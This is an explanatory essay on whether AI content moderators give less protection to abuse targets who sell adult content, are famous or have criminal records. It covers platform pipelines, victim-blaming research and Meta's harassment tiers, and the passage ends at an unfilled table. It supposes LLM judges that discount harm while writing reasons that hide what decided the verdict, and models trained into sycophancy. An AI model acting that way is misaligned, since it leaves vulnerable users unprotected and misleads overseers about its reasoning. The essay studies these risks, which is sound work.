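# Whether AI moderators discount harm to people whose past conduct seems to invite it

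## What it means for an AI moderator to discount harm

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images and accounts may stay on an online platform. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions, and since about 2025 companies have begun to hand some of them to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Psychologists have long studied the human habit of blaming victims whose past seems to invite what happened to them. An automated system could acquire the same habit from the human decisions in its training data, or from the rules people wrote for it, and remove less of the abuse aimed at sex workers, celebrities or people with criminal records. Researchers have rarely tested moderation systems for this directly, and much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as rating blame or recommending criminal sentences.

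A woman posts a holiday photo of herself, and a stranger comments that she is a worthless whore. Four versions of this hypothetical case differ only in what is known about the woman. In the first, nothing is known about her. In the second, she sells adult content by subscription. In the third, she is a celebrity, and in the fourth, she has a fraud conviction that newspapers covered.

In every version she is the *target*, the person the harmful content is aimed at. *Protection* is whatever the platform does for her, such as removing the comment or warning or banning the stranger. A *discount* is less protection for a target because of her past conduct, when the harm is the same and no written rule calls for the difference. For example, it is a discount if the platform removes the comment in the first version but leaves it up in the second, where the woman sells adult content, and no written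 rule explains the difference.

### From the comment to the appeal

The platform first has to notice the comment, either by scanning posts with software or through a user's report. TikTok relies heavily on scanning. Its policy director, Alistair Law, told British MPs that in the third quarter of 2025 the company removed 99.3% of violating content before any user reported it, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). That figure can only count violations that TikTok found at some point. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has narrowed its automatic searches to illegal content and the most severe violations, and Meta (2026) gives terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams as examples. It still hides bullying proactively for teenagers, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.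 An adult woman on Instagram therefore depends more on someone reporting the comment.

Scanning software has access to the comment and perhaps the photo and the rest of the thread, but people who could report the comment may know far more. Followers know what the woman does for a living, or what she did in the past, and if they think she deserves the abuse, they may not report it. She would then get less protection even though no machine had weighed her past. Public targets are also affected when platforms scan less. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that bullying and harassment of US lawmakers rose from 15,700 comments to 39,900 after Meta's change. These counts cover only lawmakers, so they can't show whether lawmakers fared worse than private people.

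Both routes appear in the public database where platforms must submit a reason for each moderation decision under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) includes an entry from 18 May 2026 for content that TikTok removed for harassment after automated detection and an automated decision. Another entry, received the same day, followed a user's report. Both use the same stock explanation, which forbids behaviour that "harasses, humiliates, threatens, or doxes anyone". Under that wording, none of the four women should fare worse than the others.

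Next, a *moderation classifier* scores the comment. Engineers train this kind of model on thousands of posts that people have labelled as violating or harmless. It then gives each new post a number from 0 to 1, such as 0.82, without reasons. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of the field by Google engineers Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes such models as good at detecting explicit slurs but poor at detecting sarcasm, coded language and anything that depends on context. If the classifier receives only the comment, it must give all four women the same score because the input is identical. The woman's past can affect the score if the platform also supplies the thread or her profile, or if the comment itself mentions her past, as in "go back to your subscribers, whore". In those cases, the training labels matter. Meta (2024) uses its human reviewers'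 decisions to train its technology, so if reviewers tended to dismiss abuse of sex workers, training could lower the score whenever words associated with sex work appear.

Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that may remove content at once when it is nearly certain the content breaks a rule. Less certain cases join a queue for people to review. Meta orders the queue by severity, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A comment under a celebrity's photo may move up the queue because it spreads faster. Severity depends on an estimate of harm, so a system that gave a lower estimate for harm to a sex worker would place her case further back. The public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that Meta was also using LLMs to take posts out of the queue when it was "highly confident" they broke no rule. Mistakes in this screening are hard to catch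 because a reviewer may never see the comment.

The remaining cases go to a person or to an *LLM judge*, a large language model that receives a case and a rule as text and returns a verdict, often with written reasons. The operator can change the rule by rewriting the prompt, without retraining the model. Running such a model on every post is too slow and expensive for a large platform, so Kath and colleagues use it mostly for grey areas such as sarcasm and complicated harassment. The operator also controls what the prompt tells the judge about the woman. It may include only the comment, or also the thread, her profile and a news story. If she is famous, the judge has more information to draw on, because its training text probably contained articles about her.

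Meta already uses this kind of information to detect impostors. Its newer systems analyse profile details and posting patterns, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which the latest LLMs detected fake celebrity accounts better than both the existing automation and human reviewers. A model that judges insults rather than impersonation may receive less of this information.

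Extra facts about a person can change a verdict. In a 2024 experiment by Yao, summarised by Kath and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo (an older OpenAI model) labelled messages as harmful or neutral with a user's psychological traits in the prompt. The same message could be labelled safe for one profile and harmful for another. Pairing a profane message with traits that pointed towards a neutral reading flipped up to 9% of the classifications. The experiment tested perceived harm, and the facts concerned temperament rather than sex work or fraud, but an LLM judge that discounted harm would also have to change its verdict because of facts about the person.

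Meta has moved LLMs into routine review within about a year. In March 2026 it announced advanced AI enforcement across its apps and less work for outside contractors, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as LLM-based. By June, LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests, and Meta expected AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The training data included earlier human decisions in appeals. Staff were also told to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own Muse Spark, so an audit of Gemini may be of little use for assessing Muse Spark.

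TikTok's automated systems also acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to the company's EU figures for the second half of 2025, reported in the trade publication Global Dating Insights. That figure covers all automation, not just LLMs. TikTok still called its use of LLMs a pilot in its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025), although an internal email quoted in PYMNTS's *TikTok to Lay Off Content Moderators and Adopt AI-Powered Solutions* had already credited better LLMs with "reshaping our approach".

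Human reviewers record less of their reasoning than LLM judges do. In a 2022 decision, the Oversight Board, which reviews a selection of Meta's moderation decisions, noted that Meta's moderators did not have to document their reasons beyond classifying the content, and that Meta preferred them not to infer a user's intent. X has its reviewers answer a set series of questions before they reach a verdict, because it believes that going straight to the verdict risks subjectivity (X, 2025). An LLM judge can write out its reasons, though they may leave out whatever decided the verdict.

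After the verdict, someone may appeal, whether the platform acted or did nothing. Meta has people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, which is a safeguard for the stranger. A woman in the EU whose report failed can turn to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Davies (2026) reported in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* that the centre had found that platforms systematically fail to enforce their own hate speech policies. An appeal is also likely to bring in the most information about her, and she may disclose the past that counts against her when she explains why the comment is abuse.

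Meta's published error figures could easily fail to show that its systems discount harm to some people. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongly removed content at less than 0.1% of all content users produced in a quarter, but that figure doesn't count insults wrongly left up. Meta also says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reported that claim alongside complaints from Meta staff that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Both can be true, because an average can hide errors that affect a small group. Suppose one reported insult in a hundred targets a woman who sells adult content. A system that left up every one of those would lose at most one percentage point of overall accuracy, and a modest gain elsewhere would offset the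 loss. Meta has also begun to use AI to estimate how common violating content is, and if the measuring model misses the same insults as the enforcing model, that estimate will omit them too.

### Evidence, rule and desert

A moderator can have a legitimate reason to look at a target's past. Suppose the stranger had posted a nude picture of the woman instead of an insult. A rule against *non-consensual intimate imagery*, meaning nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, requires the moderator to find out whether she agreed to this publication. Her past is then evidence, because a woman who sells nude images is more likely to have released the picture herself than a woman who has never published any.

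It is weak evidence, though, and better evidence should soon outweigh it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten such posts lack consent when the woman has never published nudes, and five in ten when she sells them. Both women now report the picture, with proof of a kind that is twenty times as likely to exist if there was no consent. The odds that consent was missing rise from 9 to 1 to 180 to 1 for the first woman (over 99%), and from 1 to 1 to 20 to 1 for the second (about 95%). A platform that removes images when the probability reaches 90% has to remove both. If it removes only the first, the evidence can't be the reason. Her work is even less relevant to the insult under the holiday photo. A rule against humiliating people applies even if the noun is accurate for a sex worker, and "worthless" doesn't describe any job.

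Past conduct can also matter because a rule gives it weight. Meta's written policy, for instance, has tiers that protect public figures less than private individuals against some attacks. The usual defence is that people must be free to criticise the powerful and the famous, even rudely. The policy may be a bad one, but a moderator that follows it is not discounting harm to celebrities, because anyone can read the policy and dispute it.

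*Desert* is the thought that she brought the harm on herself. It doesn't settle any fact the rule depends on, and no rule requires a moderator to consider it. A moderator that reasons this way is plainly discounting harm, because it gives the same harm less weight depending on who suffers it. The reasons in the table are invented, but an LLM judge could output any of them when it leaves the stranger's comment up.

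| The woman | Her past as evidence | Her past under a rule | Her past as desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells adult content | "Subscribers pay her to stage exchanges like this one." | "The rules allow sexual language on adult accounts." | "Someone who sells sex should expect the word." |
| Celebrity | "The comment quotes a line from her own show." | "Public figures get less protection from insults." | "She wanted the attention." |
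| Fraud conviction | "The commenter lost money to her and may be complaining about that." | "News coverage makes her a public figure." | "After what she did, a few insults are fair." |

Few moderators would write down anything from the last column, and companies train their models to avoid such language, but a moderator can reach the same conclusion in respectable wording. Subscribers may pay for staged insults, but a moderator that assumes this explains a comment, without checking whether the stranger who wrote it is a subscriber, is relying on a general fact about her work rather than a fact about the comment. One newspaper story about a fraud trial may or may not make someone a public figure under the platform's definition, but a moderator that reads the definition more broadly for unpopular people than for sympathetic ones is discounting harm to the unpopular, even if it cites the rule.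 The rule itself can also reflect a judgment about what people deserve, as when a platform gives celebrities less protection on the ground that they chose fame. An audit that only checks whether the model follows the policy will not flag that difference in treatment, because the policy requires it.

### Blame and protection

Most studies of victims and their pasts measure blame, perceived harm or sympathy rather than protection. *Blame* is a judgment that the target is responsible or at fault for the harm. These judgments don't always match what a moderator does. A moderator may think the celebrity asked for it and still remove the comment, because the rule forbids it. Another may feel sorry for the woman with the conviction but leave the comment up, having decided that she counts as a public figure. A third may leave a comment up without blaming the target, because it assumes that a woman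 who sells adult content reads such comments all day and barely notices one more. That assumption may be false, since the hundredth insult can hurt more than the first.

The severity ranking makes perceived harm an official factor in the pipeline, but blame and sympathy have no official role. If they affect what happens to the comment, they do so through the human decisions in the training data, a reviewer's private view of the woman, or the weight an LLM judge gives to a profile or news story.

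A blame rating is also a number on a scale, while removal is usually yes or no. Suppose a platform removes comments that score above 0.80. If the woman's past lowers a comment's score from 0.95 to 0.85, the comment is still removed. If her past lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.78, the comment stays up, although the shift is less than half as large. A model can therefore blame one woman much more than another and still protect both equally, while a difference too small for a rating study to detect can decide a borderline case. To find out what the model does with the stranger's comment, a researcher has to give it the comment and the rule, and record whether the comment comes down.

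## How people judge victims with a sexual, public or criminal past

Psychologists usually study victim blaming by asking people to rate *vignettes*, short written cases that vary in one or more details. If two groups read versions that differ only in the victim's past, any difference in their ratings beyond chance must come from that past. The participants in these experiments were not moderating a platform, but similar judgments could influence moderators' decisions and what models learn from those decisions.

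### Four accounts of victim blaming

In the 1960s the social psychologist Melvin Lerner proposed that people need to believe in a *just world*, where everyone gets what they deserve. Seeing an innocent person suffer threatens this belief. Observers can restore it by helping, but if they can't help, they may decide that the victim was not so innocent. In a 1966 experiment by Lerner and Carolyn Simmons, students watched a woman who appeared to receive painful electric shocks. Students who could end her suffering thought better of her than students who expected it to continue.

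Just-world theory holds that people want to believe that everyone gets what they deserve. When a woman who sells adult content is insulted, an observer with this belief can easily conclude that she deserved it. Harm to a blameless woman threatens the belief more, so the observer may search harder for some mistake she made. The theory can therefore predict more blame for either a disreputable victim or a respectable one, which makes it hard to refute.

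The psychologist Mark Alicke put more weight on whether the observer likes the person. According to his *culpable control* model (2000), people assign blame by judging how much control someone had over a bad outcome, including whether she intended, foresaw or caused it. But they often react to the person first, and a bad impression leads them to exaggerate her control. In one of his earlier experiments, a man speeds home and has an accident. Participants more readily named him as the main cause if he was rushing to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hiding their anniversary present, although the cocaine had no effect on his driving. The model predicts that any past an observer dislikes can increase blame, even if it has nothing to do with the harm. For example, a fraud conviction would count against a woman when a stranger insults her holiday photo, and blame for a celebrity would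 depend on whether the observer likes her.

In a 1986 essay, the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie described the *ideal victim*, the kind of person society most readily recognises as a victim. She is weak, and a big, bad stranger attacks her while she is doing something respectable in a place where nobody could blame her for being. His example was an old woman on her way home from caring for her sick sister. Sex workers and convicted fraudsters fall short of the ideal because many observers do not consider them respectable, while a celebrity falls short because she does not seem weak. On this account, people may take harm to a celebrity less seriously without blaming her for any of it.

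Laura Niemi and Liane Young studied whether observers' moral values help explain why they blame victims. They distinguished values that forbid harm to anyone, such as care and fairness, from *binding* values (loyalty, obedience to authority and purity), which hold groups together. In four studies published in 2016, people who held binding values more strongly were more likely to see victims as contaminated and tended to hold them more responsible, even after Niemi and Young accounted for politics and just-world beliefs. If they are right, two people who label the same post for a moderation company may disagree because their values differ, even if both have read the rule carefully. Participants also blamed victims less when sentences about the crime focused on the perpetrator, as in "he attacked her", rather than on the victim.

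### Sexual history

In *From Non-Traditional Sexual Behavior to Non-Legitimate Victims*, Pacilli, Pagliaro and colleagues (2024) gave each of 597 Italian adults one of four versions of a story about Paola and Giorgio, two colleagues who film themselves having sex. Paola later turns Giorgio down, and he posts the video in a work chat without her consent. The two had either been a couple for five years or gone on a single date. The versions also differed in Paola's *sexual agency*: either she had asked to film and Giorgio had reluctantly agreed, or he had asked and she had reluctantly agreed.

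Participants blamed Paola more after a single date (2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7) than after a long relationship (2.11). The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Whether Paola had asked for the video made no detectable difference to blame, but participants were less willing to help her, for example by supporting her or going to the police, if she had asked for it. Their average willingness fell from 5.59 to 5.25, or 0.3 standard deviations. The length of the relationship had no direct effect on willingness to help. A statistical model suggested a very small indirect effect, in which a single date lowered participants' opinion of Paola's morals, which increased blame and so made them less willing to help.

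Participants' blame and their willingness to help therefore depended on different facts about the same woman. Measuring only blame would have suggested that Paola's request didn't matter, although it was the detail that made participants less willing to help her. Protecting someone on a platform is closer to helping them than to blaming them, though participants may not act as they say they would.

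The effect of the single date also has two possible explanations. Participants may have disapproved of casual sex or thought it risky to let a near-stranger film. Risk alone would not easily explain why they also rated Paola less trustworthy, honest, sincere and moral after the single date. Participants' attitudes mattered more than either detail. Their scores on a sexism questionnaire accounted for about eight times as much of the variation in blame as the length of the relationship did. This fits Niemi and Young's claim that much of the difference in blame comes from the observer.

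Police officers are closer to moderators, because they decide which complaints to pursue. *Police Officer Perceptions of Non-consensual Dissemination of Intimate Images* (Zvi and Shechory-Bitton, 2020) compared 145 Israeli officers with 160 students. Everyone read about a 30-year-old woman whose ex-boyfriend distributed nude photographs of her. In one version, she took the pictures for her own use and he secretly copied them. In the other, he took them without her knowledge. She did not share the pictures with him in either version, and Israeli law treats both as the same crime.

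| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | He took the photographs secretly | She took them herself |
|---|---|---|
| Officers: the victim is entirely to blame | 1.41 | 2.16 |
| Students: the victim is entirely to blame | 1.18 | 2.35 |
| Officers: the offender should get the minimum punishment | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| Students: the offender should get the minimum punishment | 1.45 | 1.95 |

Both groups blamed the woman more if she had taken the photographs herself, by about 0.65 standard deviations among officers and 1.25 among students. Students also became more lenient towards the offender, but officers did not, and 94% of all participants were convinced he should stand trial. The officers' result is mildly encouraging for moderation because it suggests that people who know the rule can blame a victim and still enforce it. Zvi and Shechory-Bitton attribute the officers' result to training and experience,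 but the officers were also older and may have been more guarded in their answers.

Taking a nude photograph for oneself is only a slight example of a sexual past. It also created the image that the ex-boyfriend stole, so participants may have blamed the woman for making the theft possible rather than for breaking a sexual norm. But Zvi and Shechory-Bitton point out that participants also felt more anger and contempt towards her when she had taken the pictures, which a judgment about carelessness doesn't explain well. Neither reading would justify less protection, because a rule against publishing intimate images without consent applies whoever took them.

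There is much less research on sex workers as victims. Adair and Senn (2026), in *The Role of Rape Myth Acceptance, Situational Context, and Gender*, varied the origin of an intimate photograph that someone later misused. Participants felt less empathy for a victim who had made money from the photograph, and they blamed the perpetrator less if he had paid for access to it on a subscription site. Participants who endorsed *rape myths*, false beliefs that excuse sexual offenders or blame victims, also blamed the victim more. But a subscriber who pays to see a photograph has no more consent to republish it than someone who stole it. An LLM judge that treated payment as the participants did would misjudge the cases that sellers of adult content are most likely to report.

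People can also mistake a sexual past for evidence of consent. In *Behind the Illusion*, people who were coerced into making pornography describe how friends, family and colleagues took the images as proof that they had wanted to make it. Some found images they had filmed themselves especially damning, because no one else was visible. Moderators face the same difficulty when a video shows no sign of force. Sexual deepfakes are AI-made images or videos that usually put one person's face on another person's body, and moderators may overlook that the person whose body is used is also a victim. According to *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims*, these people are mostly sex workers, and researchers have studied them little or not at all.

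*An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention* (Parton and Rogers, 2026) reviews 31 studies of image-based sexual abuse from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Several found that people blame victims more for images the victims made themselves, which agrees with the Israeli results. One study found that people blamed victims less when the couple had been together for a year rather than a month, but another, which said only that the couple had been together "a short while" or "a long time", found no difference. Studies also found that participants put more blame on victims they considered promiscuous and reacted more negatively to victims who had been unfaithful.

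The review cites only one study comparing sex workers with other women, and its participants saw sex workers as more culpable for the abuse. The review found no study of how blaming a victim relates to intervening on her behalf, although separate research suggests that bystanders are less likely to intervene if she took the image herself. We can therefore be fairly confident that people blame victims for self-made images, but much less confident that selling such images adds to the blame. Courts have long worried about this kind of victim-blaming, and many restrict evidence about a complainant's sexual history.

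### Past wrongdoing

*When Online Harassment Is Perceived as Justified* (Blackwell, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment closest to the moderation of insults. The researchers recruited 160 people through Twitter and showed them a tweet in which one woman, Amy, obscenely insults another, Sarah, and tells her to kill herself. One group learned nothing about Sarah, a second read that she had stolen $100 from an elderly couple, and a third read that she had stolen $10,000. Participants then rated how appropriate, deserved and justified the tweet was on seven-point scales.

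The theft made the tweet seem far more deserved. Compared with the group that knew nothing about Sarah, participants told of the $100 theft rated the tweet 1.6 points more deserved, and those told of the $10,000 theft rated it 1.9 points more deserved. They also rated it 1.1 and 1.2 points more justified, respectively. These are large effects, about 0.8 to 1.3 standard deviations. The difference between the two thefts was not significant, so participants showed little sign of matching the punishment to the size of the crime. Ratings of how appropriate the tweet was did not differ significantly among the three groups.

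A moderator applying a platform's rule usually has to decide whether a message harasses someone, which is close to the question about appropriateness. A moderator who thinks Sarah deserved the tweet can still decide that it is harassment and remove it. Beliefs about what she deserves can have more influence when the rule doesn't settle the decision, for example when a bystander decides whether to report the tweet, a reviewer estimates its severity, or an LLM judge decides whether the context excuses it. The wording of the task could therefore change how much Sarah's theft matters. A person asked whether the tweet breaks a specific rule would probably give the theft less weight than a person asked how bad the tweet is.

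That hope depends on a null result, which warrants caution. With only about fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on appropriateness. The tweet may also have been too extreme for a theft to make it seem acceptable. One participant who knew nothing about Sarah wrote that telling someone to kill themselves was always inappropriate, but that the rest of the tweet "depends on context, which is not available". A milder insult, such as "thief" or "disgusting person", might well have seemed more appropriate once participants knew what she had done. Moderators see many more messages of that kind, and a small change in judgment can alter the verdict on them.

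Blackwell and colleagues also asked participants what they would do if they saw the tweet. Some said they would report it or send Sarah a supportive message, but most said they would do nothing. One participant would not "go to bat for her" because she had stolen. Others were afraid of becoming targets themselves. If people are less likely to report abuse when the victim has done something wrong, such victims will get less protection on platforms that rely on reports.

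All 432 participants in a second experiment were told that Sarah had stolen $1,000, so it can't show how the theft affected their ratings. The replies beneath the tweet varied. Five replies supporting Amy made no significant difference to the ratings. When a sixth reply objected to Amy's behaviour, participants rated the tweet as less deserved (by 0.7 points) and less justified (by 0.5) than participants who saw no replies. An LLM judge that receives a whole thread also receives such replies, and a hostile crowd may not be the only part of the thread that could sway it.

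### Fame

Most people do not disapprove of fame, so a celebrity's past differs from a thief's. The likelier risk, which Christie's account suggests, is that observers think a celebrity can cope with the harm. Fido, Rao and Harper tested this with sexual deepfakes in *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements*. In their first experiment, 290 British adults read about Taylor, who makes fake pornographic videos of Ashley and shares them with friends. Ashley was either a celebrity or a barista.

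Participants thought the deepfake videos did less harm to Ashley when Ashley was a celebrity, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but they did not blame the celebrity more overall. The difference came mainly from men, who rated the harm 0.8 points lower for the celebrity. Women rated it 0.15 points lower, which could be due to chance. Men also considered the deepfake less criminal when Ashley was famous.

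In a second experiment, 364 British adults judged deepfakes of a celebrity, a friend and a stranger. When the perpetrator shared the video, average harm ratings were about 4.9 for the celebrity and 6.0 for the friend or the stranger. Participants blamed the stranger very slightly more than the celebrity. This time the gap in harm ratings was similar among people attracted to men and people attracted to women, so men alone can't account for it. However, the stories differed in more than fame. For instance, the friend had once shared a drunken kiss with the perpetrator, and the celebrity in one version was a real film star. Each participant also judged all the cases, so they may have compared victims in ways that a moderator looking at one report wouldn't.

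In a later experiment, reported in *Judgement Differences of Types of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse*, Fido, Rushton and colleagues (2024) asked 207 people about a celebrity or a business consultant who had suffered domestic abuse, sexual abuse or the sharing of intimate images. The victim's fame made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the victim, how much harm they saw or how criminal they thought the act was. The researchers suggest that participants may have felt little connection with a nameless, invented celebrity, or that the public has become more sympathetic to victims. The experiment also split its participants among six versions, so each group was small. It used no deepfakes, and people may dismiss a fake video of a celebrity more readily than a real one. The researchers say the earlier deepfake research showed more blame for celebrities, but the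 tables in that research show no such overall effect.

Results differ again for ordinary online abuse, where a celebrity's own behaviour strongly affects how much people blame her. Hand, Ingram and colleagues (2024), in *Initial tweet valence, abuse volume, and observer Dark Tetrad characteristics influence perceptions*, showed participants tweets by six female celebrities, each with six replies, of which two or four were abusive. On a five-point scale, average blame was 3.23 when the celebrity's own tweet was negative, 1.22 when it was neutral and 1.28 when it was positive. Participants also considered the abuse less severe after a negative tweet, though the difference was much smaller (3.29, against 3.63 and 3.58). More abusive replies made the incident seem more severe but did not change blame.

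The same paper reports earlier research on men in which participants blamed celebrities less than ordinary users and considered abuse of celebrities more severe. One explanation is a "halo" from the celebrities' perceived attractiveness. The deepfake experiments found the opposite effect of fame on perceived harm. Together, the studies suggest that fame can lower the harm people see in a sexual deepfake, and that a celebrity who has just posted something unpleasant will get much of the blame for the abuse that follows. They do not support a general claim that people blame the famous more.

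Famous victims do face public blame. *What do you expect?*, an analysis of interviews and statements by nine celebrities targeted with sexual deepfakes, lists blaming narratives among the obstacles to seeking redress. Such accounts reveal blame that ratings of invented cases can miss, but without a comparison group they can't show whether private people face less of it.

### Evidence that points the other way

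Being a victim can also improve a person's reputation. In 2021 Jillian Jordan and Maryam Kouchaki reported a *virtuous victim effect* across 17 experiments with 9,676 participants. People often rated a victim of wrongdoing as more moral than someone who had behaved the same way but had not been wronged. Jordan and Kouchaki argue that this favourable view motivates people to help victims and punish offenders. Their result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of just-world theory, in which observers protect their belief that the world is fair by thinking less of the person who suffers.

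Jordan and Kouchaki's finding is less of a problem for the claim that a victim's past matters, because they compared victims with non-victims rather than victims with different pasts. In a hypothetical example, observers rate an ordinary woman's morals at 5 out of 7 and a sex worker's at 4, and suffering the same wrong adds half a point to each. Both ratings rise, but the sex worker's is still a point lower. The effect would count against a discount only if it raised ratings more for people with a disreputable past, closing the gap.

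Cathaleene Jones and Elliot Aronson challenged this more directly in 1973. Their participants acted as jurors in a rape case in which the victim was married, a virgin or divorced, at a time when divorce made a woman less respectable. Participants assigned more fault to the married woman and the virgin than to the divorced woman. Jones and Aronson had predicted this from just-world theory, reasoning that people who can't fault a victim's character will fault her actions instead. Yet participants also gave the attacker a longer sentence if his victim was married than if she was divorced, so the married woman also received more protection, if a longer sentence counts as protection.

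Jones and Aronson's finding about fault is a poor guide to which victim people will blame, because later research on police officers mostly does not repeat it. Zvi and Shechory-Bitton describe one study in which officers held a rape victim with a "bad" reputation more responsible than one with a "good" reputation. They also describe research on real cases in which a victim's moral character affected how credible officers found her. In another study, provocative clothing increased the responsibility that officers assigned to a complainant but did not affect her credibility or the likelihood of charges.

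Just-world belief also does not consistently predict which observers blame victims. In Fido and colleagues' two deepfake experiments, people who believed more strongly in a just world blamed victims somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.18 out of a maximum of 1 in the first. In the 2024 experiment by Fido, Rushton and colleagues, the belief did not predict blame for victims of image sharing. No single account explains all these results. The culpable control account best fits the result for the thief, because her theft had nothing to do with Amy. The ideal victim account fits the result for the celebrity, whom people considered less harmed but no more to blame.

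### How these judgments could reach a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. If that text often excuses abuse of certain people, the model can learn those excuses too. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan showed that software can pick up attitudes from text in this way. They found that numerical representations of words learned from web text reproduced associations that psychologists had measured in people, such as a link between women's names and family.

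Victim-blaming text is also easy to find, including in official sources. Parton and Rogers describe police-led safety campaigns in Britain that appeared to make potential victims responsible for preventing sexual crimes, and an Australian video about sexting that critics accused of blaming the girl in it. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* reports that some news stories about sexual assault present the accuser as the victim of an assault, while others present the accused as the victim of an allegation. But the web also contains a great deal of criticism of victim blaming, and most of the British campaigns quickly disappeared after objections. The presence of blaming text alone doesn't establish which view a model will apply to a sex worker's complaint.

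People's judgments of victims could reach AI moderators more directly through the labels they attach to posts, because a moderation classifier learns to reproduce those labels. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. The experiments on how people judge victims suggest that the choice of annotators could matter in a similar way. Many AI researchers have collected labels through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In Blackwell and colleagues' second experiment, participants recruited there rated the abuse of Sarah as more deserved than Twitter users did (4.02 against 3.15), and also as more justified and more appropriate.

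Judgments of victims can also depend on the rater's nationality and gender. Eaton, Scott and colleagues, in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, questioned 1,925 adults and found that Americans blamed deepfake victims more than British and Australian participants did. Men saw less harm than women did. The study did not vary the victims' fame or past conduct, so it shows only that different groups of raters would judge the same image differently.

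Companies often collect several labels for each post and keep the majority answer. This removes individual quirks but not a bias that most annotators share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each annotator has a 90% chance of labelling an insult as abuse if the target is an unknown woman, but only a 70% chance if she is a sex worker. With three independent annotators, the majority recognises the abuse 97% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second, so the gap only shrinks from 20 percentage points to 19. If each annotator had only a 40% chance of recognising the abuse of the sex worker, the majority would recognise it 35% of the time, and adding more annotators would lower that figure further.

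No study described here shows that annotators label abuse of sex workers, celebrities or offenders more leniently under a platform's actual rules. Annotators who see only the comment may not know who the target is. It is more plausible that such leniency entered Meta's training data through appeal decisions, because those reviewers may have known about the target's past.

Missing reports could distort the same data before anyone labels them. Foresta, Tonei and Vecchi (2026), in *Context and the Perception of Harm*, asked 602 British adults about identical sexual harassment in the street and in private messages online. Participants rated the online version less serious by about 7% of the average rating, and their willingness to report it was 13% lower. The experiment did not vary the victim's past. If a disreputable past had a similar effect, platforms would receive too few reports of abuse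 against some targets, and a model trained on reported posts would have fewer examples of that abuse to learn from.

Preference ratings could also lead a model to discount harm to these victims. After a language model has learned from text, developers often have people compare two of its answers, then train it to produce more answers like the preferred ones. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters tended to favour answers that matched a user's stated views. If a user writes that a celebrity "asked for it", a rater may prefer an answer that agrees, and training would then make such answers more likely. Many developers also use AI models as raters, and these models could pass on a bias they had already learned from the web.

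Developers can counter this bias at this stage too, by telling raters to mark down any answer that blames a victim. Raters would catch "she asked for it" far more easily than a verdict that leaves the insult online because it is "unlikely to cause serious harm". Participants in the deepfake experiments saw less harm to celebrities without blaming them more, so a rater who shared their view could approve the second verdict and believe it contained no victim blaming. Whether raters do this when they compare moderation verdicts is still an open question.

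## Platform rules and laws that protect some people less

An AI moderator can protect some people less than others by following its instructions. Meta and X have both written rules that give celebrities less protection than private people, and some rules on intimate images exclude images made for sale. A moderator that applies these rules is not discounting harm, but the target still loses the protection. To apply such a rule, the platform must also find out who the target is, and a biased moderator can misuse that information.

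### Meta's four tiers

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy divides attacks into four tiers, and a target's status determines how many tiers protect them. Meta defines public figures as state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over a million followers on social media and people who receive "substantial news coverage". It also has a category of "limited scope" public figures, such as people known mainly for activism or journalism and people who became famous involuntarily. It classes all other adults as private individuals.

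Under Tier 1, which covers everyone, Meta removes calls for a person's suicide, severe sexualised commentary, attacks on people for having suffered sexual assault, and derogatory terms about sexual activity. Its examples of such terms are "whore" and "slut", so it has to remove the stranger's comment that the woman is a worthless whore in all four versions of the case. Meta would also have to remove the tweet telling Sarah to kill herself, from the experiment by Blackwell and colleagues, if it were posted on Meta's platforms, whatever she had stolen.

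Some Tier 1 protections are weaker for adult public figures. Meta removes wishes for a celebrity's death, or statements that her looks are inferior, only if someone "purposefully exposed" her to them. When Meta introduced a version of this rule for remarks about looks in 2021, its head of safety said it covered those that tagged or mentioned the public figure or appeared on her account (Davis, in *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment*). The rule would therefore cover a comment under the celebrity's holiday photo, but might not cover the same words on the commenter's own page.

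Tier 2 covers private adults, limited scope public figures and all minors. It forbids claims about their sexual activity, content that sexualises adults, and comparisons to vermin, germs or filth. Tier 3 adds protection from targeted cursing, contempt and negative claims about character, but private adults have to report these attacks themselves. Tier 4 protects only private minors, for example from allegations of crime.

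The table applies these tiers to five possible comments under the holiday photo. In these examples, the seller of adult content has fewer than a million followers. Meta also gives its moderators internal guidance, so actual verdicts may differ.

| Comment | Nothing known, or sells adult content | Celebrity | Fraud conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
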